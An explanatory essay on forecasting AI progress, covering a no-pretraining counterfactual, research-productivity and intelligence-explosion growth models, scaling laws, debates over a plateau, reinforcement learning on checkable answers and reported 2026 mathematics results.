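### If it had never arrived

If pretraining on raw text had never worked, but computers and labelled datasets had kept growing, many of the AI products of 2017 would still have worked, because they didn't depend on such pretraining.

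| Product or forecast around 2017 | What it relied on | Without pretraining on text |
|---|---|---|
| Photo search and speech recognition | Labelled photos and transcripts | Survives |
| Machine translation | Existing human translations | Survives, but is weaker for languages with few translations |
| Programs that play Go | Simulated games | Survives |
| Driverless taxis in mapped cities | Labelled sensor data, simulation and recordings of traffic | Mostly survives |
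| Facebook's M, a general personal assistant | Open-ended language understanding | Fails |
| Andrew Ng: AI can soon automate most mental tasks that take a person under a second | Labels for every task | True only where someone pays for the labels |
| Frey and Osborne: computers could do 47% of US jobs, perhaps by 2033 | Abilities that carry over between many jobs | Very unlikely by that date |
| Marcus: executives investing heavily in AI may be disappointed | No advance | Probably comes true |

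Facebook launched its chatbot M in 2015 and later cut it back to a few tasks such as calendar entries. In this imaginary world, chatbots would probably have stayed at about that level. There would be no general writing or programming assistants, and Alpöge would not have had Claude to help him prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Radford and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment. They trained the same transformer on the labelled data alone, and its average score across a set of language tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9. When they kept the pretraining and replaced the transformer with an older type of network, the score fell only to 69.1. Pretraining therefore mattered more in this test than the transformer design.

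The experiment overstates how different the world would have looked in 2018. On a similar set of tests, the best earlier system for each task scored 74.0 on average, against 75.1 for GPT and 82.1 for the larger version of BERT. Some of those earlier systems already used a little pretraining, but researchers could clearly get quite far by designing a separate system for each task. An observer in June 2018 could easily have missed GPT's importance. The gap became obvious only when the models could do tasks that nobody had prepared them for.

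Without pretraining, the world would have been much like the one Robin Hanson described, in which each use of deep learning needs its own data and specialists. It might not have had an AI winter. Labels for 10,000 tasks at $10,000 each cost $100 million, which is little for the large technology companies, and their photo, speech and advertising systems already worked. Hinton made a similar point in *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, when he said that AI had already done great things, so it couldn't all be hype. A smaller boom seems more likely than a collapse, although the carmakers' broken promises would have hurt more without chatbots to take their place.

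### Did the predicted breakthrough come?

In 2019 LeCun predicted that the next AI revolution would come from "self-supervised learning with massive amounts of data and very large networks", which describes GPT-3 well. Chatbot developers also followed the order of his recipe. They pretrained a model on raw text, trained it further on examples written by people, and finished with reinforcement learning. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, the cherry on LeCun's cake, to teach models to reason, so DeepMind's reply was also partly right.

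LeCun thinks the most important part is still missing. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he wrote that self-supervised learning "works great", but that generating predictions works only for text and other data made of separate symbols. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, Facebook's parent company. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which are meant to predict the physical consequences of actions so that a machine can plan.

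Its method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), turns the visible part of a video into one list of numbers and the hidden part into another. A separate part of the system predicts the second list from the first. The loss measures the distance between the predicted list and the real one, so the system never has to predict pixels. In a video of a tree on a windy day, the lists can record that there is a tree and leave out the movement of each leaf. The designers have to prevent the system from producing the same list for every video, because its predictions would then always be perfect even though it had learned nothing.

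LeCun says AMI's models can already flag physically impossible events in a video, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. This is close to the test he set with the floating toy car. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from his circle in May 2026 supported the training method but also showed that current models are brittle.

By then, researchers were also training networks on unlabelled images. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* reports that in 2021 Meta pretrained a network called SEER on a billion random unlabelled images and got excellent results on a range of vision tasks. Waymo's networks also learn from unlabelled recordings, but they predict only the movements of other road users, which takes far fewer numbers than predicting every pixel.

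One of LeCun's favourite arguments compares amounts of data. The public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and he says that roughly as much reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years. If the child is awake for 12 hours a day, that is about 1.6 million bytes per waking second. The argument shows there is plenty of video to learn from, but it is weaker as evidence that vision is necessary, since children born blind also grow up with common sense. Most of the visual bytes also repeat what the child saw a moment earlier, while people wrote the text to convey something.

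LeCun accepts that language models are useful and have a market. But he told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that they would "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence, and Brown University (2026) quoted him in April calling the industry's bet that they will "complete BS". LeCun has a rival company to promote, and Gamble's firm has invested in it. Brown University also suggested that investors were starting to agree with him, but the $1.03 billion his company raised is only about 0.4% of what companies invested in AI in 2024. Some other researchers share his doubts. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who had studied language models for more than seven years when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end.

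Whether the breakthrough came depends on which of LeCun's statements one tests. He said in 2016 that significant progress would require better unsupervised learning, which then improved, and progress followed. He also wanted machines to learn how the physical world works by watching it, as baby animals do, and that has happened only in part. This second goal was already in his 2016 abstract, so he hasn't changed his standard. But he expected common sense about the physical world to come early, as the basis for everything else. Instead, models that started from text have helped to settle famous problems in mathematics, while household robots remain rare. LeCun could be right about robots and wrong about how far language models can go in science.

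### The right need and the wrong route

LeCun, Hinton and many others correctly saw that AI had to learn without labels, but they were much worse at saying how. LeCun's slides are mostly about video and adversarial networks, and they list missing words in text as just one of the things a machine might fill in. Hinton expected back-propagation to be abandoned, but GPT-3 depended on it completely. Marcus thought learning without labels would do little for open-ended inference, where language models later made some of their most surprising gains.

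The breakthrough was hard to recognise because little of it was new. Decades earlier, IBM's speech researchers had estimated the probability of the next word. OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) describes GPT as a combination of "two existing ideas", transformers and unsupervised pretraining. Deep learning also relied on an old idea. Back-propagation was more than 30 years old when MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* looked back at deep learning's rise. People who were waiting for a completely new principle could overlook an old one that had started to work because of a better network, more text and faster computers.

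A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that at least one method will meet a need, as well as the chance for each method. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster in 2016 gave video prediction a 30% chance of providing a general method within ten years, adversarial networks 20% and text prediction 10%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. The forecaster would have been fairly optimistic about the breakthrough while ranking text prediction, the method that succeeded, as the least likely to provide it.

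Correctly identifying a need is little help in predicting when somebody will meet it. Yngve described the "semantic barrier" in machine translation in 1964, and researchers took about half a century to get past it. LeCun's decade was about right, and GPT came less than two years after his talks. He may now be right that robots have to learn from video, but the method that works might not be JEPA.

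## Computer chips and the theory that ideas are getting harder to find

Forecasters who know which advance they need still have to guess how long it will take. Computer chips improved steadily for decades, but this took more and more research effort. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's Law, and AI researchers benefited from every doubling. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They find that progress takes increasing research effort almost everywhere they looked.

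### Eighteen times the effort

A quantity that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of ln 2 / 2, or about 35% a year. To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average income of male graduates. The result is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

Research productivity is progress divided by research effort. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose about 18-fold. If effort in 1971 counts as 1, research productivity fell from 35 to 35 / 18, or about 1.9. An 18-fold fall over 43 years is ln 18 / 43, or 6.7% a year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports 6.8%, because effort rose slightly more than 18-fold. At that rate, research productivity halves about every ten years.

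The size of the decline depends on which spending counts as chip research, since companies like IBM and Samsung also work on other things. In the 2017 working paper, the decline ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold under different ways of dividing up their budgets. Gaps in the early data would also exaggerate the decline. If the economists had missed half of the research done in 1971, for example, the true rise in effort would be 9-fold, and the decline would still be about 5% a year.

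### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

| What improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Corn yields, counting only seed research | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | −9.9% |
| Corn yields, also counting crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 5.3-fold | −6.2% |
| Cotton yields, also counting crop protection | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
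| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | Up 9-fold | −3.5% |
| Heart disease deaths, counting clinical trials | 1968–2011 | Up 24-fold | −7.2% |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | Up 23-fold | About −5% |

Cotton is the only exception, and only when research on pesticides and other crop protection counts as effort.

The medical results are less certain. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by counting publications, and that count could rise just because scientists write more papers about the same amount of work. For cancer as a whole, research productivity fell by only 0.6% a year when they counted every publication, but much faster when they counted only clinical trials. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year by 2006. Between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, cancer research had become more productive.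 Ideas can evidently get easier to find for a while, and this could also happen in a young field like deep learning.

Research productivity has fallen in the US economy as a whole, not only within individual fields. If new fields had made up for the decline in old ones, as electric power might have done after steam, it would have held up. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests this with total factor productivity, which is the output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen 23-fold while the growth rate of total factor productivity has fallen by a factor of about 1.8, so research productivity has fallen about 41-fold (23 × 1.8). At this rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

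### Why steady progress needs growing effort

The usual model of this process has one main equation:

g = θ × S^λ / A^β.

Here g is the growth rate of a technology, A is its current level, S is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly research gets harder, with each doubling of A dividing research productivity by 2^β.

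For g to stay constant, S^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which gives

g = λ × (growth rate of effort) / β.

Bloom and colleagues set λ = 1 in their main results. For chips, this gives 35% = 6.8% / β, so β is about 0.2, and each doubling of density makes research only about 15% harder. For the whole economy, they estimate that β is 3.4, so doubling total factor productivity makes further growth about ten times harder. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so much, not because chips were an unusually difficult field.

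If effort stops growing, progress slows but continues. With S constant, the equation gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t),

where g₀ is the starting growth rate and t is the time in years. Suppose the chip industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level. With g₀ = 0.35 and β = 0.2, the growth rate would have halved by about 1985, and density would then have taken four years to double. By 2014 chips would have been about 1,000 times as dense as in 1971, a level that real chips reached around 1991. A forecast that needed chips of that density would have come true 23 years late.

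A cut in funding has a more immediate effect. If λ = 1, halving research effort halves the growth rate at once, and if λ = 0.75 the growth rate falls by about 40%.

### When machines do the research

The number of human researchers can't grow quickly forever. AI could add artificial researchers, and more efficient software would let the same computers run more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Hinton and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, examines this possibility. It reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development work done by AI, with people giving only broad direction, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

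Suppose AI does all AI research, and the effective number of researchers is proportional to software quality, so S = kA. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). If the ratio λ/β is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is less than 1, research gets harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. With λ = 0.8 and β = 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before, and the ninth would take nearly 14 months.

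A λ of 1.40 is rather high, since it means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast. Keeping the same ratio but setting λ = 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the high λ doesn't change the result much. A bigger problem is that in the original example software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months, so the model must fail before then. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that economists have mostly tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year.

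Falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion. With λ = 1, the ratio for chips is 1 / 0.2 = 5, even though their research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. For the whole economy, the ratio is only about 0.3. These figures overstate what extra researchers could do by themselves, because the spending used to calculate them also paid for equipment.

### Estimates of the ratio for software

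*GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses a ratio of about 1.25 for software, taken from a 2024 study of fields such as computer vision and computer chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls evidence from the same study inconclusive.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest is 0.38 to 2.71. The paper measures research effort by the number of published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision.

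Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort directly at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85. They weighted each by its share of research spending, which was about two thirds for compute. Total effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, so the ratio is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96. Changing how effort is counted is enough to move the ratio from above 1 to below it.

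In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating researchers as interchangeable. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, which determines how much research a given computer can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

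An explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a separate ratio for each, and both have to exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

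An explosion happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That figure reflects poor measurement of efficiency progress more than knowledge about AI. Explosions happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest, and published estimates of that progress differ by a factor of ten.

### Researchers need computers for experiments

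Tadepalli's model leaves out the computers that researchers use for experiments. A million artificial researchers would still have to wait for test results. Ho and Whitfill include these computers by writing research input as K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is compute for experiments and L is the number of researchers. If K is fixed, doubling L raises research input by only 26%. The ratio must then be multiplied by one third, which lowers estimates of 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63.

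Compute could be an even tighter limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which researchers are a poor substitute for compute. With equal weights, it is

research input = (½ × K^−0.2 + ½ × L^−0.2)^−5.

As L goes to infinity, the term with L disappears and research input approaches 2⁵ × K, or 32K. If K and L both start at 1, even unlimited researchers could speed up progress only about 30-fold. This rules out an explosion that feeds itself indefinitely, but a 30-fold speed-up would still fit a year of progress into 12 days.

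The data aren't enough to tell which formula is right. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that the answer depends on how easily researchers can replace compute, but their two ways of estimating this give conflicting results. An intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but more plausible if small experiments can show what will work at a large scale, as they sometimes do.

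Past software progress may also have depended on growing compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of this progress could have come from better data, or from a handful of innovations that help most in very large training runs. If so, estimates of software progress from a period when compute was growing rapidly are too high for a period when compute stops growing.

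This matters if AI investment falls before machines can do the research. With β = 1.01 and software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, the constant-effort equation implies that the growth rate would halve in about six months. With Ho and Whitfill's slower rate of progress, it would halve in about 11 months. In the chip industry, the same slowdown would have taken 14 years. On this model, AI software progress would slow quickly if research effort merely stopped growing, because it has been so fast.

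### The burden of knowledge and disruptive papers

One explanation for falling research productivity is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, calls this the burden of knowledge. His 2009 study found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams, as one would expect if each person could master a smaller share of a field. The burden should be lighter for AI, because a company can train a model once and copy it, whereas every human researcher has to learn the field from the beginning.

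Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for a slowdown in citations. Their 2023 paper in *Nature* scored about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents by whether later work still cited what came before them. The score is

(a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b is the number that cite both it and its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means that the paper completely displaced earlier work, and −1 means that people always cite it alongside that work. If a = 6, b = 2 and c = 2, the score is 0.4. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

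In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues blame the database for most of this decline. If the database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Most of these papers did have references, but the database had failed to record them.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ordinary papers always average 0.02, but 20% of the papers from 1950 have no recorded references, compared with 2% of those from 2010. The overall average falls from 0.216 to about 0.04, a drop of more than 80%, even though science hasn't changed.

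Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after removing these papers. Longer reference lists could still explain some of the decline, because as lists have grown, a later paper has become more likely to cite at least one of the same sources. The disruption scores are therefore much weaker evidence of slowing science than the figures for chips and crops, which measure the technology itself.

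### Is it really ideas that are getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density rose about 3 million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity measured by transistors added per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues themselves write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

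Percentages are still the better measure for most forecasts. An extra million transistors would have been an enormous advance in 1971 but hardly matters now. Economists forecast growth in percentages, and a language model's error tends to fall by a similar proportion each time its training compute is multiplied by ten.

The decline may also have causes other than ideas getting harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares research to a car that accelerates less although the driver is using more fuel, possibly because of a fault in the car. For example, companies may be spending more of their research money on defending their market position, a possibility Bloom and colleagues raise. The paper's 2019 online appendix cites work suggesting that drug companies increasingly repeat each other's failed projects. Better institutions could fix problems like these,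 in which case β would partly reflect how people organise research and could fall.

### Ideas that may never come

The equation assumes that more effort always brings some progress. The science journalist John Horgan doubts this. In his 1996 book *The End of Science*, he argued that scientists had already made the greatest discoveries, leaving mostly details and untestable speculation. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of nature's forces by 2020, and Horgan won.

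Horgan applied the same pessimism to AI in late 2020, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* In 1984 he had edited a magazine article in which the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon take over from experts in fields such as medicine and law. When Horgan asked him about the prediction in 1998, Hayes-Roth laughed and said, "You've got a mean streak." Horgan himself thought machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence", which he called "my guess, and my hope". He reasoned that minds remained as mysterious as ever, despite great advances in neuroscience.

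That is a weak reason, because engineers don't always need to understand how people do something. IBM's speech researchers succeeded with word statistics, and next-word prediction didn't come from a theory of the mind. Horgan also quoted the AI entrepreneur Erik Larson, who wrote that "success with narrow applications gets us not one step closer to general intelligence". Language models have since become much less narrow than the programs Larson had in mind. Horgan may still be right about some idea that AI needs, but he doesn't identify one.

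Better evidence for stagnation came from researchers who retested published AI methods. Slashdot's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* relays a May 2020 report in the journal *Science* on four of these studies:

- **Pruning:** Davis Blalock and colleagues at MIT examined 81 methods for removing unneeded connections from neural networks. They found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years.
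- **Search:** a 2019 review of information retrieval concluded that performance had peaked in 2009.
- **Recommendations:** researchers reproduced seven neural network systems of the kind that streaming services use. Six did no better than much simpler methods from years earlier, once the researchers had tuned those properly. They called this "phantom progress".
- **Image retrieval:** Kevin Musgrave of Cornell compared a dozen formulas for calculating a network's loss. On equal terms, accuracy had not improved since 2006.

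Researchers can easily create phantom progress by accident. Suppose careful tuning adds three points to any method's score, and a researcher compares a tuned new method that scores 83 with an untuned old one that scores 80. The new method appears three points better, but the old one would also score 83 if tuned. Ten papers like this would report a total of 30 points of progress when there had been none. Such claims were hard to check because only 15% of AI studies shared their code, according to a review that Horgan cites.

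OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in the same month as the report in *Science*. GPT-3 used much the same method as the first GPT, with well over a thousand times as many weights. AI could therefore improve enormously even while many researchers' new ideas achieved nothing. This fits Epoch AI's suggestion that a few innovations and greater scale produced most of the progress, and it makes progress look more dependent on spending than one would expect from the number of new methods. It gives little support to Horgan, since the field advanced without most of those ideas.

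### Predictions to check

Chan and colleagues forecast that AI will be able to complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They extrapolate from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. The other predictions below follow from the theories only once somebody picks a date. "Efficiency" means how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability, and by recent estimates software improvements halve the compute needed every 4.5 to 8 months.

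| View | Date | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find, and people still do much of the research | End of 2028 | Efficiency keeps improving at today's pace only if research effort grows every year. After a year without growth, each halving takes about twice as long |
| AI can do long research projects | Mid-2028 | AI systems complete AI research projects that take a human expert several months |
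| λ/β is well above 1 and compute is no obstacle | End of 2029, if AI does all AI research by mid-2028 | The compute needed halves about every two weeks, even if companies add no new computers |
| Experiments need compute | End of 2028 | AI does most of the research at leading companies, but efficiency improves faster only where compute for experiments has also grown |
| Some needed ideas never come | End of 2028 | The newest models still fail the research debugging tasks that GPT-6 failed in 2026 and experienced people could do, despite much higher spending |
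| Much apparent progress is phantom | End of 2028 | In independent tests with equal tuning and compute, most training methods published since 2026 do no better than older ones |

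## Language models from 2020 to 2026 and the predicted wall

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger GPT would be much better. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that language models' error fell along a smooth curve as model size increased from 768 weights to 1.5 billion. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law.

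### What the 2020 formula predicts

The error is the loss on next-word prediction. For a model of the best size for its compute budget, the fit was

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. The loss is therefore proportional to C^−0.05, and multiplying compute by k multiplies the loss by k^−0.05. For a 10% lower loss, k^−0.05 has to be 0.9, so k = (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8. Halving the loss takes k = 2²⁰, or about a million.

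Optimists read the formula as a promise of steady progress. It held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of it failing at the top of that range. A company could train a few cheap models and extrapolate to estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the loss falls by about 8% a year and halves in under nine years.

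Pessimists looked at the cost of lowering the loss. If a training run costs $10 million and the price of compute stays the same, cutting the loss by 10% four times in a row would reduce it by 34% in total and raise the cost of a run to about $46 billion.

The loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Later versions of the scaling law therefore add a floor, L = L∞ + kC^−α, where C is compute and L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this form but treats it as a local fit rather than a theorem, because the slope can differ between ranges of compute.

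Text was another possible limit. The 2020 study recommended spending extra compute mostly on bigger models, with text growing only as C^0.27. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that text and model size should grow equally, each as C^0.5. With 1,000 times the compute, a model would need 6 or 7 times as much text under the old rule and 32 times as much under the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 study.

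It is hard to tell from a fall in loss how much more a model will be able to do. Suppose a programming job has 100 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, while one that does so 99.9% of the time finishes 90%. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make a model useful for work it used to fail at. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought this had happened in late 2025, when slightly better models could suddenly solve many harder coding problems.

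### Predictions of a plateau

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine *Nautilus* called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws were observed patterns that might stop holding, as Moore's Law might, and that they didn't measure comprehension.

More people began predicting a wall in late 2024. News organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. In December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but the supply of text was not. By January 2025, Caputo (2025) was warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around a method that "may be hitting a wall".

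GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and many people had expected a bigger jump. It scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 147.5 for OpenAI's best model of two months earlier. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to change society slowly, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they told readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor reason to agree with them.

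Another argument came from curve fitting. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. It had found that this length was doubling every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed. On a standard S-curve the inflection point is halfway to the ceiling, so if the curve describes task length directly, the length can at most double again. But such fits are fragile, because at 5% of the ceiling an S-curve's growth rate is only 5% below that of an exponential, a difference that noisy data can easily hide.

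In 2025, the blogger Taylor Lunt set the clearest deadline in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Lunt expects language models to be "broadly acknowledged to be plateauing" by the end of 2027. Lunt also predicts that AI won't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", that it won't outperform most AI researchers or programmers, and that useful humanoid robots won't exist outside demonstrations.

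Lunt separates shallow thinking, which is recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind finds new connections. Lunt argues that language models are bad at deep thinking, partly because of their design. GPT-3 passes each token through 96 layers, so it can do at most 96 steps of calculation before producing the next token. One of Lunt's examples is the Collatz problem, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1, more than GPT-3 has layers. A model can write down intermediate steps, but Lunt calls this a hack and compares it to a person who writes one word every ten seconds and then forgets everything else.

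### Training on answers that a program can check

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning. Companies have since applied the method on a huge scale to problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with a known result or code that has to pass tests.

In one common version of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two are right. Right attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes every token in the right attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token in the wrong attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Next time, perhaps three of the eight will be right. Nobody has to write out a solution, and a program can grade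 millions of attempts.

When reinforcement learning compares each attempt's reward with the average, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, because every reward equals the average. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but one that solves it 0.01% of the time has a chance of less than 1%. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the model already knows. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that supplies knowledge and later stages as letting the model access it.

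This training weakens Lunt's argument about layers. A model that has learned to write out its working can do the 111 Collatz steps one after another and go back if it detects a mistake. Lunt's comparison with amnesia is also too strong, because attention lets the network use many of its intermediate results from earlier tokens, as well as the tokens themselves.

The best evidence for how much reinforcement learning added comes from Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the post, lists these figures:

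| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, the larger model called Orion in 2024 news reports, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. o3 scored 22 points more with almost no change in pretraining loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had failed, OpenAI's best model in the spring of 2025 would probably have been close to GPT-4.5, and the people who saw a wall in 2024 would have looked right.

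Epoch AI finds that the best score on its own index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began at about the time companies turned to reasoning models.

### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, when the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40%, and by September 2026 it was 94%, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

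FrontierMath problems have known answers, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can find new mathematics. But in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

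Three days after that proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula has 20! terms, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A computer can still find the determinant in a few thousand steps, because the minus signs allow a shortcut. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to find the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid, so the permanent has no such shortcut. Both proofs come with versions that the Lean program can check.

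### Did pretraining hit a wall?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) measures loss on code that OpenAI took from its codebase and kept out of the training data, and proposes that AI companies use loss as a shared measure when they agree on safety limits.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that models began to produce major results in mathematics at about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of 2.7, which means that GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of 0.76, the perplexity is 2.1.

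In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. A power law would have predicted a slowdown.

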